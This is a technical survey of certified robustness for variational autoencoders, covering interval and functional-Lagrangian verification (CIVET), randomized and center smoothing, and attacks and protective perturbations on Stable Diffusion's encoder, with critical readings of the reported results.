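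### The functional Lagrangian verifier

Xu and colleagues certify a trained model with a verifier based on the functional Lagrangian, which Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Make Sure You're Unsure*. The verifier splits a network into parts and bounds each one separately, but keeps some information about how the parts are connected.

For a VAE split at the latent code, let e(z) be the reconstruction error for a code z, and let h(z) be any function at all. Adding and subtracting h leaves the average error unchanged:

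E[e(z)] = E[e(z) − h(z)] + E[h(z)].

If every code lies in a bounded set S, then for every allowed d,

E[e(z)] ≤ max over z in S of [e(z) − h(z)] + max over d of E[h(z)].

The first maximum involves only the decoder and the second only the encoder. Every choice of h gives a valid bound, so the verifier can search for a good h by gradient descent without risking a false certificate. Ordinary Lagrangian methods use a linear h. Berrada and colleagues allow any function and prove that the best choice makes the bound exact, though finding it is generally intractable.

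Suppose that the code z lies in [0, 1], its mean is at most 0.6, its standard deviation is at most 0.2, and e(z) = z². The range of z alone gives a bound of 1 on the mean of e(z). With h(z) = z, the first maximum is 0, because z² never exceeds z on this interval, and the second is 0.6, so the bound is 0.6. With h(z) = z², the bound is 0.6² + 0.2² = 0.4, which is exact.

If e(z) is 1 when the error exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, its average is the probability that the error exceeds the threshold, which an error quantile limits. But Gaussian codes are unbounded, so S can't contain all of them. Berrada and colleagues note that one can instead require the values to be bounded with high probability, and a support set meets this requirement.

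Berrada and colleagues suggest that their method could be used to verify the robustness of a VAE's average reconstruction error, but their experiments are on Bayesian and dropout networks, whose weights are random. On one Bayesian classifier for MNIST, their method raised the share of images with certified labels from 60.2% to 74.6%, but added about 520 seconds to the baseline's 16 seconds. Xu and colleagues combine their version of the verifier with interval bounds, so overly wide intervals can still loosen their certificates.

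### Results on MNIST and CIFAR10

Xu and colleagues compared CIVET with standard training and with adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. The models were convolutional, with 32 latent coordinates for MNIST and 64 for CIFAR10. The table gives mean squared error per pixel, averaged over the test set. The latent attack is untargeted and maximises a KL divergence between codes.

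| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Training | No attack | Latent attack | Maximum damage attack | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Standard | 0.0023 | 0.0652 | 0.0873 | 0.1426 |
| | Adversarial | 0.0025 | 0.0093 | 0.0102 | 0.0648 |
| | CIVET | 0.0027 | 0.0065 | 0.0078 | 0.0089 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Standard | 0.0023 | 0.0764 | 0.0922 | 0.1884 |
| | Adversarial | 0.0027 | 0.0154 | 0.0386 | 0.0972 |
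| | CIVET | 0.0031 | 0.0163 | 0.0261 | 0.0274 |
| CIFAR10, 2/255 | Standard | 0.0041 | 0.0216 | 0.0188 | 0.0340 |
| | Adversarial | 0.0041 | 0.0068 | 0.0049 | 0.0167 |
| | CIVET | 0.0049 | 0.0053 | 0.0054 | 0.0055 |
| CIFAR10, 8/255 | Standard | 0.0041 | 0.0562 | 0.0801 | 0.2098 |
| | Adversarial | 0.0043 | 0.0173 | 0.0093 | 0.0760 |
| | CIVET | 0.0062 | 0.0087 | 0.0124 | 0.0153 |

For MNIST, Dathathri and colleagues used a tolerance of 40.97 in squared distance, which over 784 pixels is a mean squared error of about 0.052. Only CIVET's average bounds on MNIST are below this tolerance, and they are below it at both budgets. The bounds for some individual images may still be much larger.

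Adversarial training makes a model much harder to attack but not easy to verify. At a budget of 0.1 on MNIST, the proved error bound for the adversarially trained model is more than six times the error that the stronger attack achieved, while the two differ by 14% for CIVET.

The table compares adversarial training with CIVET under two attacks in each of four settings. Adversarial training has the lower error in three of the eight comparisons: the latent attack on MNIST at 0.3 and the maximum damage attack at both CIFAR10 budgets. Judged by the more damaging of the two attacks, CIVET has the lower error in all four settings. A better attack could not reverse this ranking, because CIVET's proved bound in each setting is lower than the error an attack has already achieved on the adversarially trained model.

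The attack figures for every model may be too low, because the maximum damage attack evidently missed more damaging perturbations. This attack targets the output directly, yet on CIFAR10 it often did less damage than the latent attack. On the adversarially trained model at 8/255, it reached an error of 0.0093, while the latent attack reached 0.0173.

CIVET loses more accuracy as the budget grows. Its error without an attack is 17% higher than the standard model's at the smaller MNIST budget and 51% higher at the larger CIFAR10 budget.

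The published text gives the standard model's bound on MNIST as 0.01426, but the table gives 0.1426. The smaller value can't be right, because an attack within the same budget produced a larger error, 0.0873.

### Against Lipschitz-VAEs

Xu and colleagues also trained Lipschitz-VAEs, which hold σ constant and limit how far each network can stretch distances. On MNIST, both the Lipschitz-VAEs and the CIVET models used small fully connected networks with ten latent coordinates, following Barrett and colleagues. On CIFAR10, both used convolutional networks. The Lipschitz-VAEs had GroupSort activations and the CIVET models had ReLU.

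| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Training | No attack | Latent attack | Maximum damage attack | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Lipschitz | 0.0049 | 0.0168 | 0.0211 | 0.0253 |
| | CIVET | 0.0038 | 0.0114 | 0.0197 | 0.0230 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Lipschitz | 0.0064 | 0.0366 | 0.0409 | 0.0486 |
| | CIVET | 0.0043 | 0.0412 | 0.0359 | 0.0507 |
| CIFAR10, 2/255 | Lipschitz | 0.0083 | 0.0089 | 0.0096 | 0.0105 |
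| | CIVET | 0.0049 | 0.0053 | 0.0054 | 0.0055 |
| CIFAR10, 8/255 | Lipschitz | 0.0112 | 0.0178 | 0.0252 | 0.0267 |
| | CIVET | 0.0062 | 0.0087 | 0.0124 | 0.0153 |

CIVET reconstructs clean images better than the other method in every setting, and its proved bounds on CIFAR10 are a little over half as large. On MNIST the two methods' bounds are close, with CIVET's 9% lower at a budget of 0.1 and 4% higher at 0.3. CIVET also does worse against the latent attack at 0.3. The choice of network mattered more on MNIST than the choice of method. At a budget of 0.1, CIVET's bound was 0.0230 for the fully connected network and 0.0089 for the convolutional one.

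The comparison puts the Lipschitz bounds at a disadvantage, because the theorem of Barrett and colleagues concerns ℓ2 perturbations and these tests use ℓ∞. On MNIST, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 allows ℓ2 norms of up to 2.8. With encoder and decoder constants of 5, the Lipschitz bounds would then let the reconstruction move by up to 70, or by up to 17.5 with the sigmoid counted correctly. Two MNIST images are never more than 28 apart, so the first bound is useless and the second nearly so.

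The proved figures for the Lipschitz-VAEs therefore probably come from the same interval-based verifier as the others, not from the theorem. If so, the table measures how well interval bounds work on Lipschitz-VAEs, which were trained for a different kind of proof, while CIVET trained its networks on interval bounds at the same budget used in the test. The clean error of the Lipschitz-VAEs also changes with the budget, although their training method doesn't use one. Xu and colleagues may have chosen a different Lipschitz constant for each budget.

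An interval certificate for an ℓ∞ budget also holds for an ℓ2 budget of the same size, though the converse is false. No pixel can change by more than the ℓ2 norm of the whole perturbation, so a certificate for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 covers every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.1. But each certificate holds for only one image, so the verifier must compute a new one for every image.

### FIRE and the RAFA attack

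The wireless experiments use FIRE, a system that Liu, Singh and colleagues introduced in 2021. A base station with several antennas needs to know the downlink channel, which is how the signal changes on its way to each phone. In many networks, phones measure this channel and send the result back, which takes up a lot of spectrum. FIRE instead predicts the downlink channel from the uplink signal that the station already receives. Its encoder compresses the uplink channel into a code, and its decoder turns the code into an estimate of the downlink channel rather than a copy of the input.

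The same proof applies, with the error measured against the true downlink channel. Xu and colleagues report it as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels,

SNR = −10 log₁₀( ‖H − H*‖² / ‖H*‖² ),

where H is the estimate and H* is the true channel. Higher is better. At 10 dB the squared error is a tenth of the signal's energy, and at 0 dB it equals the signal's energy.

In later work, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced RAFA, the Radio Frequency Attack, implemented it in hardware and showed that it could severely degrade FIRE in the real world. Xu and colleagues re-implemented FIRE as best they could, with seven linear layers in each network and 50 latent coordinates. They used the 10,000 measurements that Liu and colleagues had collected by moving an antenna around a 10-by-7-metre space full of obstacles and reflectors. The budget is a percentage of the average amplitude of the unattacked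 channel estimates.

| Budget | Training | No attack | Under RAFA | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Standard | 17.79 dB | 5.35 dB | 4.12 dB |
| | Adversarial | 17.81 dB | 7.18 dB | 6.89 dB |
| | CIVET | 16.58 dB | 16.27 dB | 15.02 dB |
| 20% | Standard | 17.79 dB | 14.32 dB | 1.28 dB |
| | Adversarial | 17.40 dB | 15.24 dB | 4.69 dB |
| | CIVET | 16.34 dB | 15.98 dB | 14.61 dB |
| 25% | Standard | 17.79 dB | 10.16 dB | −2.35 dB |
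| | Adversarial | 17.40 dB | 14.09 dB | 3.17 dB |
| | CIVET | 15.82 dB | 15.43 dB | 13.88 dB |

CIVET has much stronger proved bounds than the standard model. At 25%, its guaranteed SNR of 13.88 dB limits the squared error to about 4% of the signal's energy, while the standard model's bound allows a squared error of 1.7 times the signal's energy. Without an attack, CIVET's SNR is about 1 to 2 dB lower than the standard model's.

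Under RAFA, the standard model drops to 5.35 dB at a budget of 15% but only to 14.32 dB at 20%, and the adversarially trained model shows the same pattern. This is odd because a larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so the best attack cannot become weaker. If the 15% figures are right, the attacks at 20% and 25% missed perturbations that the 15% attack had already found, and their results are weak evidence of robustness.

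The 15% figures could also be the wrong ones. For the adversarially trained model, the proven upper bound on the error is only 7% above the error that RAFA produced, whereas on MNIST at a budget of 0.1 it was more than six times as large. Either way, the size of CIVET's advantage under attack is uncertain, because its lead over the standard model is 11 dB at 15% and less than 2 dB at 20%.

RAFA is also a universal attack, which uses the same perturbation for every input. CIVET's certificate covers a stronger attacker, who can choose a different perturbation for each input. Xu and colleagues expect that training only against universal perturbations could recover some accuracy while keeping similar robustness to them.

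### Training time and tighter boxes

On CIFAR10 with a budget of 8/255, CIVET took 296 minutes to train on an Nvidia A100 processor, compared with 73 for a Lipschitz-VAE, 68 for adversarial training and 45 for standard training. Most of the extra time comes from propagating three boxes through the decoder. With only the 95% box, training took 86 minutes, but the error without an attack rose from 0.0062 to 0.0075 and the proved bound from 0.0153 to 0.0219. Both are lower than the Lipschitz-VAE's 0.0112 and 0.0267.

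CIVET works with any differentiable method of bounding a deterministic network, so it can use improvements from certified training of classifiers. Xu and colleagues tried one, SABR, which first finds a harmful perturbation and then propagates a small box around it instead of the whole input box. Their small box was a tenth as wide as the full one. The error without an attack fell from 0.0062 to 0.0054, and the proved bound fell slightly, from 0.0153 to 0.0151. With SABR, the training loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst case, but the certificate is still valid because the verifier checks the whole input box after training.

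*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes AD-CERT, a classifier method that trains a student network with the help of a teacher, and tests it on MNIST, CIFAR10 and TinyImageNet. AD-CERT would need adapting before it could bound a reconstruction error. *RST* (2026) attaches a certificate to a VAE, but the certificate uses only the encoder's mean code, not the decoder, so it doesn't bound the reconstruction error.

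## What does randomized smoothing guarantee?

Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box, whereas Lipschitz and interval proofs start from its weights. It runs the network on many noisy copies of an input, combines the outputs into one, and bounds how far a perturbation can move the result. Researchers first developed the method for classifiers, and Kumar and Goldstein extended it to outputs such as images.

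### A vote among noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier into a smoothed one. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ to every pixel, runs the original classifier on many such copies, and returns the most common class. Suppose that under this noise the most common class has probability at least p_A and every other class has probability at most p_B. Then no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

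R = (τ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

changes the smoothed classifier's answer.

With τ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. A perturbation of norm 0.5 moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by one standard deviation. In the worst case, the boundary is flat and perpendicular to the shift, as in Camuto and colleagues' argument about latent codes, and the winning class's share of the vote falls from 90% to Φ(1.28 − 1), about 61%. At a norm of 0.64, that share falls to 50% and the result can change.

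Camuto and colleagues needed a linear approximation of the encoder to work out how far the attacker can shift the code. Randomized smoothing adds noise to the pixels, so the shift is the perturbation itself. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the class probabilities alone can't justify a larger radius.

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the certificate relies on sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and 100,000 more to bound its probability, with at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the certified radius is only about 3.8τ.

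On ImageNet, a model with τ = 0.25 classified 67% of images correctly without an attack, and 49% correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. For a radius of at least 3, the best choice was τ = 1, and these figures fell to 44% and 12%.

### Why images need something other than a vote

Two noisy copies of an image almost never produce exactly the same reconstruction or latent code, so 10,000 copies produce 10,000 different outputs with one vote each.

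An average is the obvious substitute, and *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) uses one for networks that output a single number, but averaging many different reconstructions blurs them. Averaging latent codes can be worse. If half the noisy copies of a digit have codes in one cluster and half in another, the average lies between the clusters, where training may not have determined the decoder's output.

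Kumar and Goldstein also point out that a few extreme outputs can move an average a long way. If 99 outputs are close to 0 and one is 1,000, the mean is about 10. A certificate for an average therefore needs a limit on the size of the outputs. Pixel values have such a limit, but latent codes usually don't.

### The centre of a small ball

Kumar and Goldstein's method, center smoothing, returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs. A ball of radius R contains every point within distance R of its centre, using whatever distance the user has chosen.

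Let f be the original network and f̄(x) the centre for the input x. Choose R so that, for every perturbation d within the budget ρ, the ball of radius R around f̄(x) contains more than half of the outputs for noisy copies of x + d. The theorem then states that

distance( f̄(x), f̄(x + d) ) ≤ 2R whenever ‖d‖₂ ≤ ρ.

The proof compares two balls. The first has centre f̄(x) and radius R, and contains more than half of the outputs for noisy copies of x + d. The second is the smallest ball that contains at least half of those outputs, and its centre is f̄(x + d). Its radius can't exceed R, because the first ball also contains at least half. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so the balls overlap. Any point in the overlap is within R of both centres, so by the triangle inequality the centres are at most 2R apart.

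R can be found without trying every perturbation, because whether an output falls inside a given ball is a yes-or-no question, and the bound for classifiers applies to it. If an output for the clean image falls inside the ball with probability p, then under a perturbation of norm ρ that probability is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ρ/τ). To guarantee that the ball contains more than half of the outputs under attack, it must contain more than a fraction Φ(ρ/τ) of the outputs for the clean image. When ρ = τ, that fraction is 84%.

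### From samples to a certificate

Finding the smallest ball exactly can be too expensive, and the true distribution of outputs is unknown. The practical procedure therefore works with samples:

1. Run the network on n noisy copies and choose the output with the smallest median distance to the others. A ball around this output needs at most twice the smallest possible radius, which raises the final bound from 2R to 3R.
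2. Run n fresh copies to check that the ball still contains at least half of the outputs, less a small tolerance Δ. If the check fails, abstain.
3. Run m more copies and measure how far each output lies from the chosen centre.
4. Let R̂ be the distance that covers a fraction q of these outputs, where

q = Φ( Φ⁻¹(½ + Δ) + ρ/τ ) + √( ln(1/α₂) / 2m ).

The certified output change is 3R̂. The tolerance Δ allows for error in finding the centre, and the square root allows for error in estimating the quantile from m samples.

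In most experiments, Kumar and Goldstein used n = 10,000, m = 1,000,000 and Δ = 0.05. They allowed a failure probability of 0.005 each for finding the centre (α₁) and for the quantile (α₂), which gives the overall 99%. This 99% applies to each attacked image separately, because α₁ in the proof is the chance of failing to find the centre for the attacked image, although the theorem is worded as if the 99% covered all perturbations at once. An attacker who can submit the same image hundreds of times might eventually get a run that fails.

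Suppose an image has one pixel, the network doubles it, and the budget is 0.2. The true effect of an attack is then at most 0.4. The table shows the certified change for three noise levels, using the settings above.

| Smoothing noise τ | ρ/τ | Share q | R̂ | Certified change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 | 87.1% | 0.61 | 1.82 |
| 0.13 | 1.5 | 95.0% | 0.52 | 1.57 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 98.5% | 0.49 | 1.46 |

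Less noise gives a tighter certificate here, and Kumar and Goldstein found the same in their experiments. But with these settings, ρ/τ can't go above about 2.8, because q would then exceed 100%.

Even the best certificate in the table is more than three times the true effect, and the gap widens when the output can vary in more directions. Suppose a linear autoencoder preserves ten directions of an image exactly and discards the rest. A perturbation of norm 0.2 moves its output by at most 0.2. With τ = 0.2, the certified change is about 2.3, even if the procedure finds the perfect centre. This is because the noise moves the output in all ten directions at once, while the attacker's perturbation is limited to a total norm of 0.2 across them.

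### The models that Kumar and Goldstein certified

Each experiment measured the median certified change over fifty inputs.

| Model | What the attacker perturbs | Distance between outputs | ℓ2 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, MNIST and CIFAR10 | The image | Total variation, angle, ℓ2 | 0.2–1.0 |
| Reconstruction from 256 measurements, MNIST and CIFAR10 | The measurements | Total variation, angle, ℓ2 | 0.2–1.0 |
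| BigGAN, an image generator | The 128-number latent code | LPIPS, a perceptual distance | 0.01–0.05 |
| Face detector, CelebA | The image | One minus the overlap of the boxes | 0.1–0.5 |

None of these models is a VAE, so Kumar and Goldstein did not certify a VAE's encoder, decoder or full reconstruction. The autoencoder was an ordinary convolutional one that mapped each image to a fixed latent code of 256 numbers. BigGAN is a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The BigGAN experiment comes closest to certifying a decoder, since both the noise and the attack are in the latent code.

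Most of the certified changes appear only in plots. In the ℓ2 tests, which used ρ/τ = 2, they stayed below 19.04 on MNIST and 37.69 on CIFAR10. Averaging the outputs of any network whose pixels stay between 0 and 1 would give those two figures as certificates. They are easy to stay below, because 19.04 is about two-thirds of the largest possible distance between two MNIST images.

The certificate for BigGAN is looser because LPIPS satisfies the triangle inequality only up to a factor of two. The certified change is then 10R̂ instead of 3R̂. The budgets are also tiny. A code of 128 standard Gaussian numbers has a typical length of about 11, and Lu and Chen attacked VAE decoders with budgets of up to 1 or 2. (The text gives Δ = 0.8 for this experiment, but Δ can't exceed 0.5, so 0.08 is probably what they used.)

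The result is clearest for the face detector. With ρ/τ = 2, the box for an attacked photograph was guaranteed to overlap the original box by at least 80% for every attack budget up to 0.5.

To measure the loss of quality, Kumar and Goldstein compared the smoothed output with the original network's output. The difference grew with the budget but stayed well below the certified change. This comparison leaves out any quality lost by training the autoencoders on noisy images, because that loss affects both outputs. Without noise in training, both the certificates and the match with the original output got worse.

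### Why a VAE's own noise is no substitute

A VAE already adds Gaussian noise, but only after the encoder has processed the image. The smoothing proof depends on how many standard deviations an attacker can shift the noisy quantity. When the noise is added to the pixels, that number is ρ/τ for any network. When it is added to the code, the number is the shift in μ divided by σ, which depends on how sharply the encoder's output changes with its input.

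In the two-pixel encoder z₁ = 0.5x₁ + 4x₂, a change of 0.1 in x₂ shifts the code by 0.4, which is four standard deviations if σ = 0.1. If the coefficient of x₂ were 400, the shift would be 400 standard deviations. With pixel noise of τ = 0.1, however, the same change in x₂ is one standard deviation for either coefficient.

The steep slope still matters, but pixel noise makes the sensitivity to x₂ measurable, even though that sensitivity has no effect on the ELBO. The noise alone spreads the codes with a standard deviation of about 0.4 for the first encoder and 40 for the second, and the certified change is correspondingly larger for the second.

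This works because the noise is much larger than the attack. To match an attack of norm 0.1, the noise must have a size of about 0.1 in each of an MNIST image's 784 directions, which gives it a total norm of about 2.8.

Adding noise inside a network can also yield a certificate, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists an intermediate representation as one place to add it. This requires a bound on how far a perturbation can move that representation, which the Lipschitz constant b provides for a VAE. The encoder also computes σ(x) from the image, so an attacker may be able to change the amount of latent noise, whereas the user fixes τ.

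A VAE can keep its latent sampling under randomized smoothing because Cohen and colleagues' theorem allows the original function to be random, and center smoothing uses the same bound on probabilities. Each run would draw new pixel noise and a new η for the latent sampling, and the certificate would cover the combined result.

### Smoothing an encoder's features

No smoothing certificate for a VAE appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work is *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which certifies encoders that turn images into features for other models. It scales each feature vector to length 1 and averages the vectors over noisy copies of the image. The certificate bounds the cosine similarity between the averaged features of an attacked image and the original features of the clean one. This similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same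 way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Let S be ½(1 + c), where c is the average similarity between the features of noisy copies and those of the clean image. If Φ⁻¹(S) exceeds ρ/τ, then for any perturbation within the budget the similarity is at least

2Φ( Φ⁻¹(S) − ρ/τ ) − 1.

With c = 0.9, S is 0.95. For τ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.25, the similarity stays above about 0.75.

Xia and colleagues tested three encoders, using 10,000 noisy copies of each image. The table gives the average ℓ2 radius within which the similarity stays above 0.5, for τ = 0.5. The last column gives the results with two added networks, one that removes noise before the encoder and one that adjusts the features after it.

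| Encoder | Alone | With the added networks |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.101 | 0.455 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.134 | 0.514 |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.009 | 0.363 |

The encoders stayed frozen, so the gains came entirely from handling noise better. The same idea could improve the certificate of an existing VAE without retraining it. But this guarantee would be of little use for a VAE, because scaling the code to length 1 discards information that the decoder needs. A similarity of 0.5 also allows an angle of 60 degrees between the two vectors, and the theorem doesn't limit how much such a change could alter the decoder's output.

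Another approach is to classify complicated outputs so that smoothing can again take a vote. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a classifier to sort a model's answers into categories. For a VAE, a classifier could label each reconstruction, and the ordinary radius formula would then certify that most reconstructions of noisy copies still show a 7. That guarantee may be closer to what a user cares about than an ℓ2 distance, but it depends on the classifier being right.

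*Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) and *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) also use smoothing in latent space, to certify classifiers of generated images against changes to the latent code.

### Compared with bounds on the network itself

The main advantage of smoothing is that it works with any architecture. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this the black-box property, because the certificate depends on a measured probability and the size of the budget, not on the network's internals. Center smoothing could therefore certify an autoencoder that uses standard attention, even though standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. The user can also choose a distance that suits the task.

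With the main settings, certifying one image takes about 1.02 million passes through the network. Kumar and Goldstein needed one to three minutes per input on a single graphics card. At two minutes each, the 10,000 test images of MNIST would take about two weeks. Fewer samples would often be enough. In the one-pixel example with τ = 0.2, cutting m from a million to a thousand raises the certified change by only 16%, from 1.82 to 2.11.

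Each smoothed output takes 20,000 passes with these settings, even without a certificate, because the procedure has to find and check the centre. A Lipschitz-VAE or a VAE trained with CIVET needs only one pass.

A smoothing certificate applies only to the smoothed model, as *Position* (2025) explains for classifiers. A user who runs the original VAE once per image has no such guarantee. Lipschitz and interval proofs, by contrast, cover the network that the user runs.

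Center smoothing avoids the blur of averaging because in practice it returns one actual reconstruction. But the model reconstructs a noisy copy of the image and can't recover fine detail that the noise has destroyed. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that smoothed classifiers tend to perform poorly when the original classifier can't handle Gaussian noise, and a VAE trained only on clean images could have the same problem. Noise is less of a problem for larger images, which Cohen and colleagues observe can tolerate more of it per pixel before their content becomes unrecognizable.

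The noise also limits how large a budget is practical. Kumar and Goldstein's ℓ2 budgets for images, 0.2 to 1.0, are similar in size to the margins of Lipschitz-VAEs. To cover every perturbation within CIVET's smaller MNIST budget, which allows ℓ2 norms up to 2.8, center smoothing with the main settings would need noise with τ of about 1. Since pixels run from 0 to 1, noise that strong would hide most of the digit.

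## Are the autoencoders inside image generators fragile too?

Barrett et al. and Xu et al. certified VAEs with at most 64 latent coordinates. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion contain much larger VAEs. Many of the people who attack these are artists or photographers who perturb their own pictures to stop others from imitating their work.

### Diffusion on latent codes

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model. Its encoder compresses an image into a code, a diffusion model works on the code, and its decoder turns the result back into an image. This saves a lot of computation, because a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values and its code has only 16,384.

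During training, the model mixes each code z with Gaussian noise n:

z_t = √ā_t · z + √(1 − ā_t) · n,

where ā_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the timestep t rises. A network learns to predict n from the noisy code, the timestep and a text prompt. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise, removes the predicted noise step by step, and decodes the code that remains.

Image generators use the encoder when imitating existing pictures, but not when generating an image from text alone. *VOID* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods of imitation. An imitator can edit a picture by encoding it, adding noise up to some timestep and removing the noise under a new prompt, or can fine-tune the model on the codes of a few pictures to teach it a face or a style. Both methods start with the encoder, so a perturbation that corrupts the code affects every later step.

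*Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* describes several protection tools that exploit this. PhotoGuard searches for an ℓ∞-bounded perturbation that moves the picture's code close to a misleading target code, which is essentially a latent-space attack. Glaze shifts an artwork's features towards those of a version in another style. Mist attacks the encoder and the diffusion model together. Nightshade poisons a generator's training data, so that a prompt for a cake might produce a car.

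These tools reverse the usual roles, because the attacker is the picture's owner and a robust encoder would benefit the imitator.

### Attacks that bypass the encoder

Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, tested how much these attacks depend on the encoder. They started from an existing attack on DreamBooth, a method that fine-tunes a generator on a few pictures of one subject. That attack changes pixels, so its gradients pass back through the encoder. They instead changed each number in the latent codes directly, by up to 16/255, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v2.1 on the altered codes.

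The attack became much weaker. Images decoded from the codes showed unexpected changes in style, and the fine-tuned model produced similar images, without the severe distortion that the pixel attack caused. Yang and colleagues conclude that the encoder is the vulnerable component.

This was a small experiment, judged by eye. It also doesn't separate the effect of the encoder's gradients from the effect of the size of the change in the code. If the encoder amplifies the perturbation, a limit of 16/255 on each pixel may let an attacker change the latent numbers by much more than 16/255. The encoder would still be a weak point, but we wouldn't know whether the diffusion network could withstand a larger change in the code.

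### Raising the encoder's noise

VOID, another protection tool, attacks the encoder's standard deviation σ(x) instead of its mean. Qiu and colleagues chose this target after estimating how strongly five encoders respond to changes in their input.

| Encoder | Lipschitz constant of the mean | Of the standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1 | 0.67 | 5.59 | 8.3 |
| Stable Diffusion v2 (D16) | 0.88 | 12.76 | 14.6 |
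| Stable Diffusion v3 | 0.63 | 6.10 | 9.6 |
| SDXL | 0.86 | 3.95 | 4.6 |
| SDXL-EQ | 0.87 | 3.91 | 4.5 |

These values are probably estimates, because computing the exact constant of such a large network is impractical. The worst case could be much higher, so a certificate could not rely on them.

The main part of VOID maximises the sum of the standard deviations σ over all latent coordinates. Suppose a coordinate has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so that every sampled value is close to 1. If the perturbation raises the standard deviation to 5, about a third of the samples fall below −4 or above 6, and the value reveals little about the picture. A second part weakens the text prompt's influence by reducing the variation in the difference between the noise the network predicts with the prompt and without it.

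In small VAEs, by contrast, Camuto and colleagues found that most of the damage came through the mean. The difference may arise because the autoencoders in latent diffusion models are trained mainly for accurate reconstruction. This favours a very small σ, which an attacker can then raise a lot.

Qiu and colleagues used an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and perturbed only the half of each picture where changes are hardest to see. They computed the perturbations on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and compared VOID with 24 other protections. The table gives some of the results, averaged over five datasets and six imitation methods. FID measures how much two sets of images differ, so here a higher value means better protection.

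| Protection | Against fine-tuning | Against editing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 22 | 6 | 14 |
| PhotoGuard | 32 | 23 | 28 |
| Glaze | 139 | 49 | 94 |
| Mist | 143 | 48 | 96 |
| Smooth | 66 | 161 | 113 |
| VOID | 405 | 326 | 365 |

In a separate test of the components, attacking σ alone gave an average FID of 366, compared with 344 for the complete method. The attack on the encoder therefore causes most of the damage. Restricting the perturbation to less noticeable areas weakens the attack somewhat but makes the perturbation harder to see.

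Qiu and colleagues argue that older protections fail partly because the diffusion process weakens them. At timestep 700, a perturbation of the code has shrunk to about a fifth of its original size, but the formula for z_t shrinks the picture's own code by the same factor. The perturbation is therefore smaller relative to the added noise, but not relative to the picture. The measurements still support the conclusion for ACE, one of the stronger protections, whose FID fell from 168 at timestep 100 to 10 at timestep 900, while VOID's rose from 286 to 306 over the same range.

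### How far the attack on σ carries over

VOID remained about as effective on three other models related to Stable Diffusion. This may be because they use the same autoencoder, since Qiu and colleagues mention differences in text encoders, fine-tuning and distillation but not in autoencoders. On two newer models, FLUX.1 Kontext and FLUX.2 Klein, the FID was only 105 and 87. The edited pictures had distorted colours and content but did not turn into noise.

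Qiu and colleagues also tested ways for an imitator to undo the protection. VOID still protected images much better than the older tools after blurring, JPEG compression and several purification methods. DiffShortcut, the most effective of the listed countermeasures, reduced VOID's FID to between 113 and 172. In a stronger test, the team retrained the encoder and the diffusion network together on the protected picture. This took about two hours and 79 GB of memory, and the output was still badly blurred.

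An imitator could also use the encoder's mean instead of a random code. This would remove the noise that VOID amplifies, and any remaining damage would have to come through the mean. The main evaluation doesn't include this countermeasure.

The attack on σ also defeats some defences for classifiers. OSCP and DBLP use latent diffusion models to clean an image before passing it to a classifier. They kept an ImageNet classifier's accuracy at 74 to 75% against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with a budget of 4/255. VOID, without its visual restrictions, reduced the accuracy to about 0.1%.

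### Retraining Stable Diffusion's encoder

SRL-VAE, the method in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, makes Stable Diffusion's encoder more robust through adversarial training. For each training image, a ten-step output attack searches for the perturbation of at most 8/255 in ℓ∞ norm that makes the reconstruction as wrong as possible. The encoder then learns to give the perturbed image a code that decodes to the clean image. The decoder stays frozen so that the encoder still works with the existing diffusion model.

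An extra term keeps the new encoder close to the old one on clean images:

α ( ‖μ(x) − μ₀(x)‖² + ‖log σ²(x) − log σ₀²(x)‖² ),

where μ₀ and σ₀ come from the original encoder and α is 0.01. Training used 100,000 images and took about seven hours on four graphics cards.

The table compares the two encoders. PSNR measures pixel-by-pixel accuracy on a logarithmic scale, and LPIPS measures perceptual distance. In the last three rows, FID compares edits of protected pictures with edits of the unprotected originals.

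| Test | Better value | Original encoder | SRL-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, COCO: PSNR | higher | 23.68 | 24.46 |
| Clean images, COCO: LPIPS | lower | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Clean images, COCO: FID | lower | 8.79 | 7.92 |
| Clean images, ImageNet: PSNR | higher | 23.53 | 24.48 |
| Clean images, ImageNet: LPIPS | lower | 0.15 | 0.16 |
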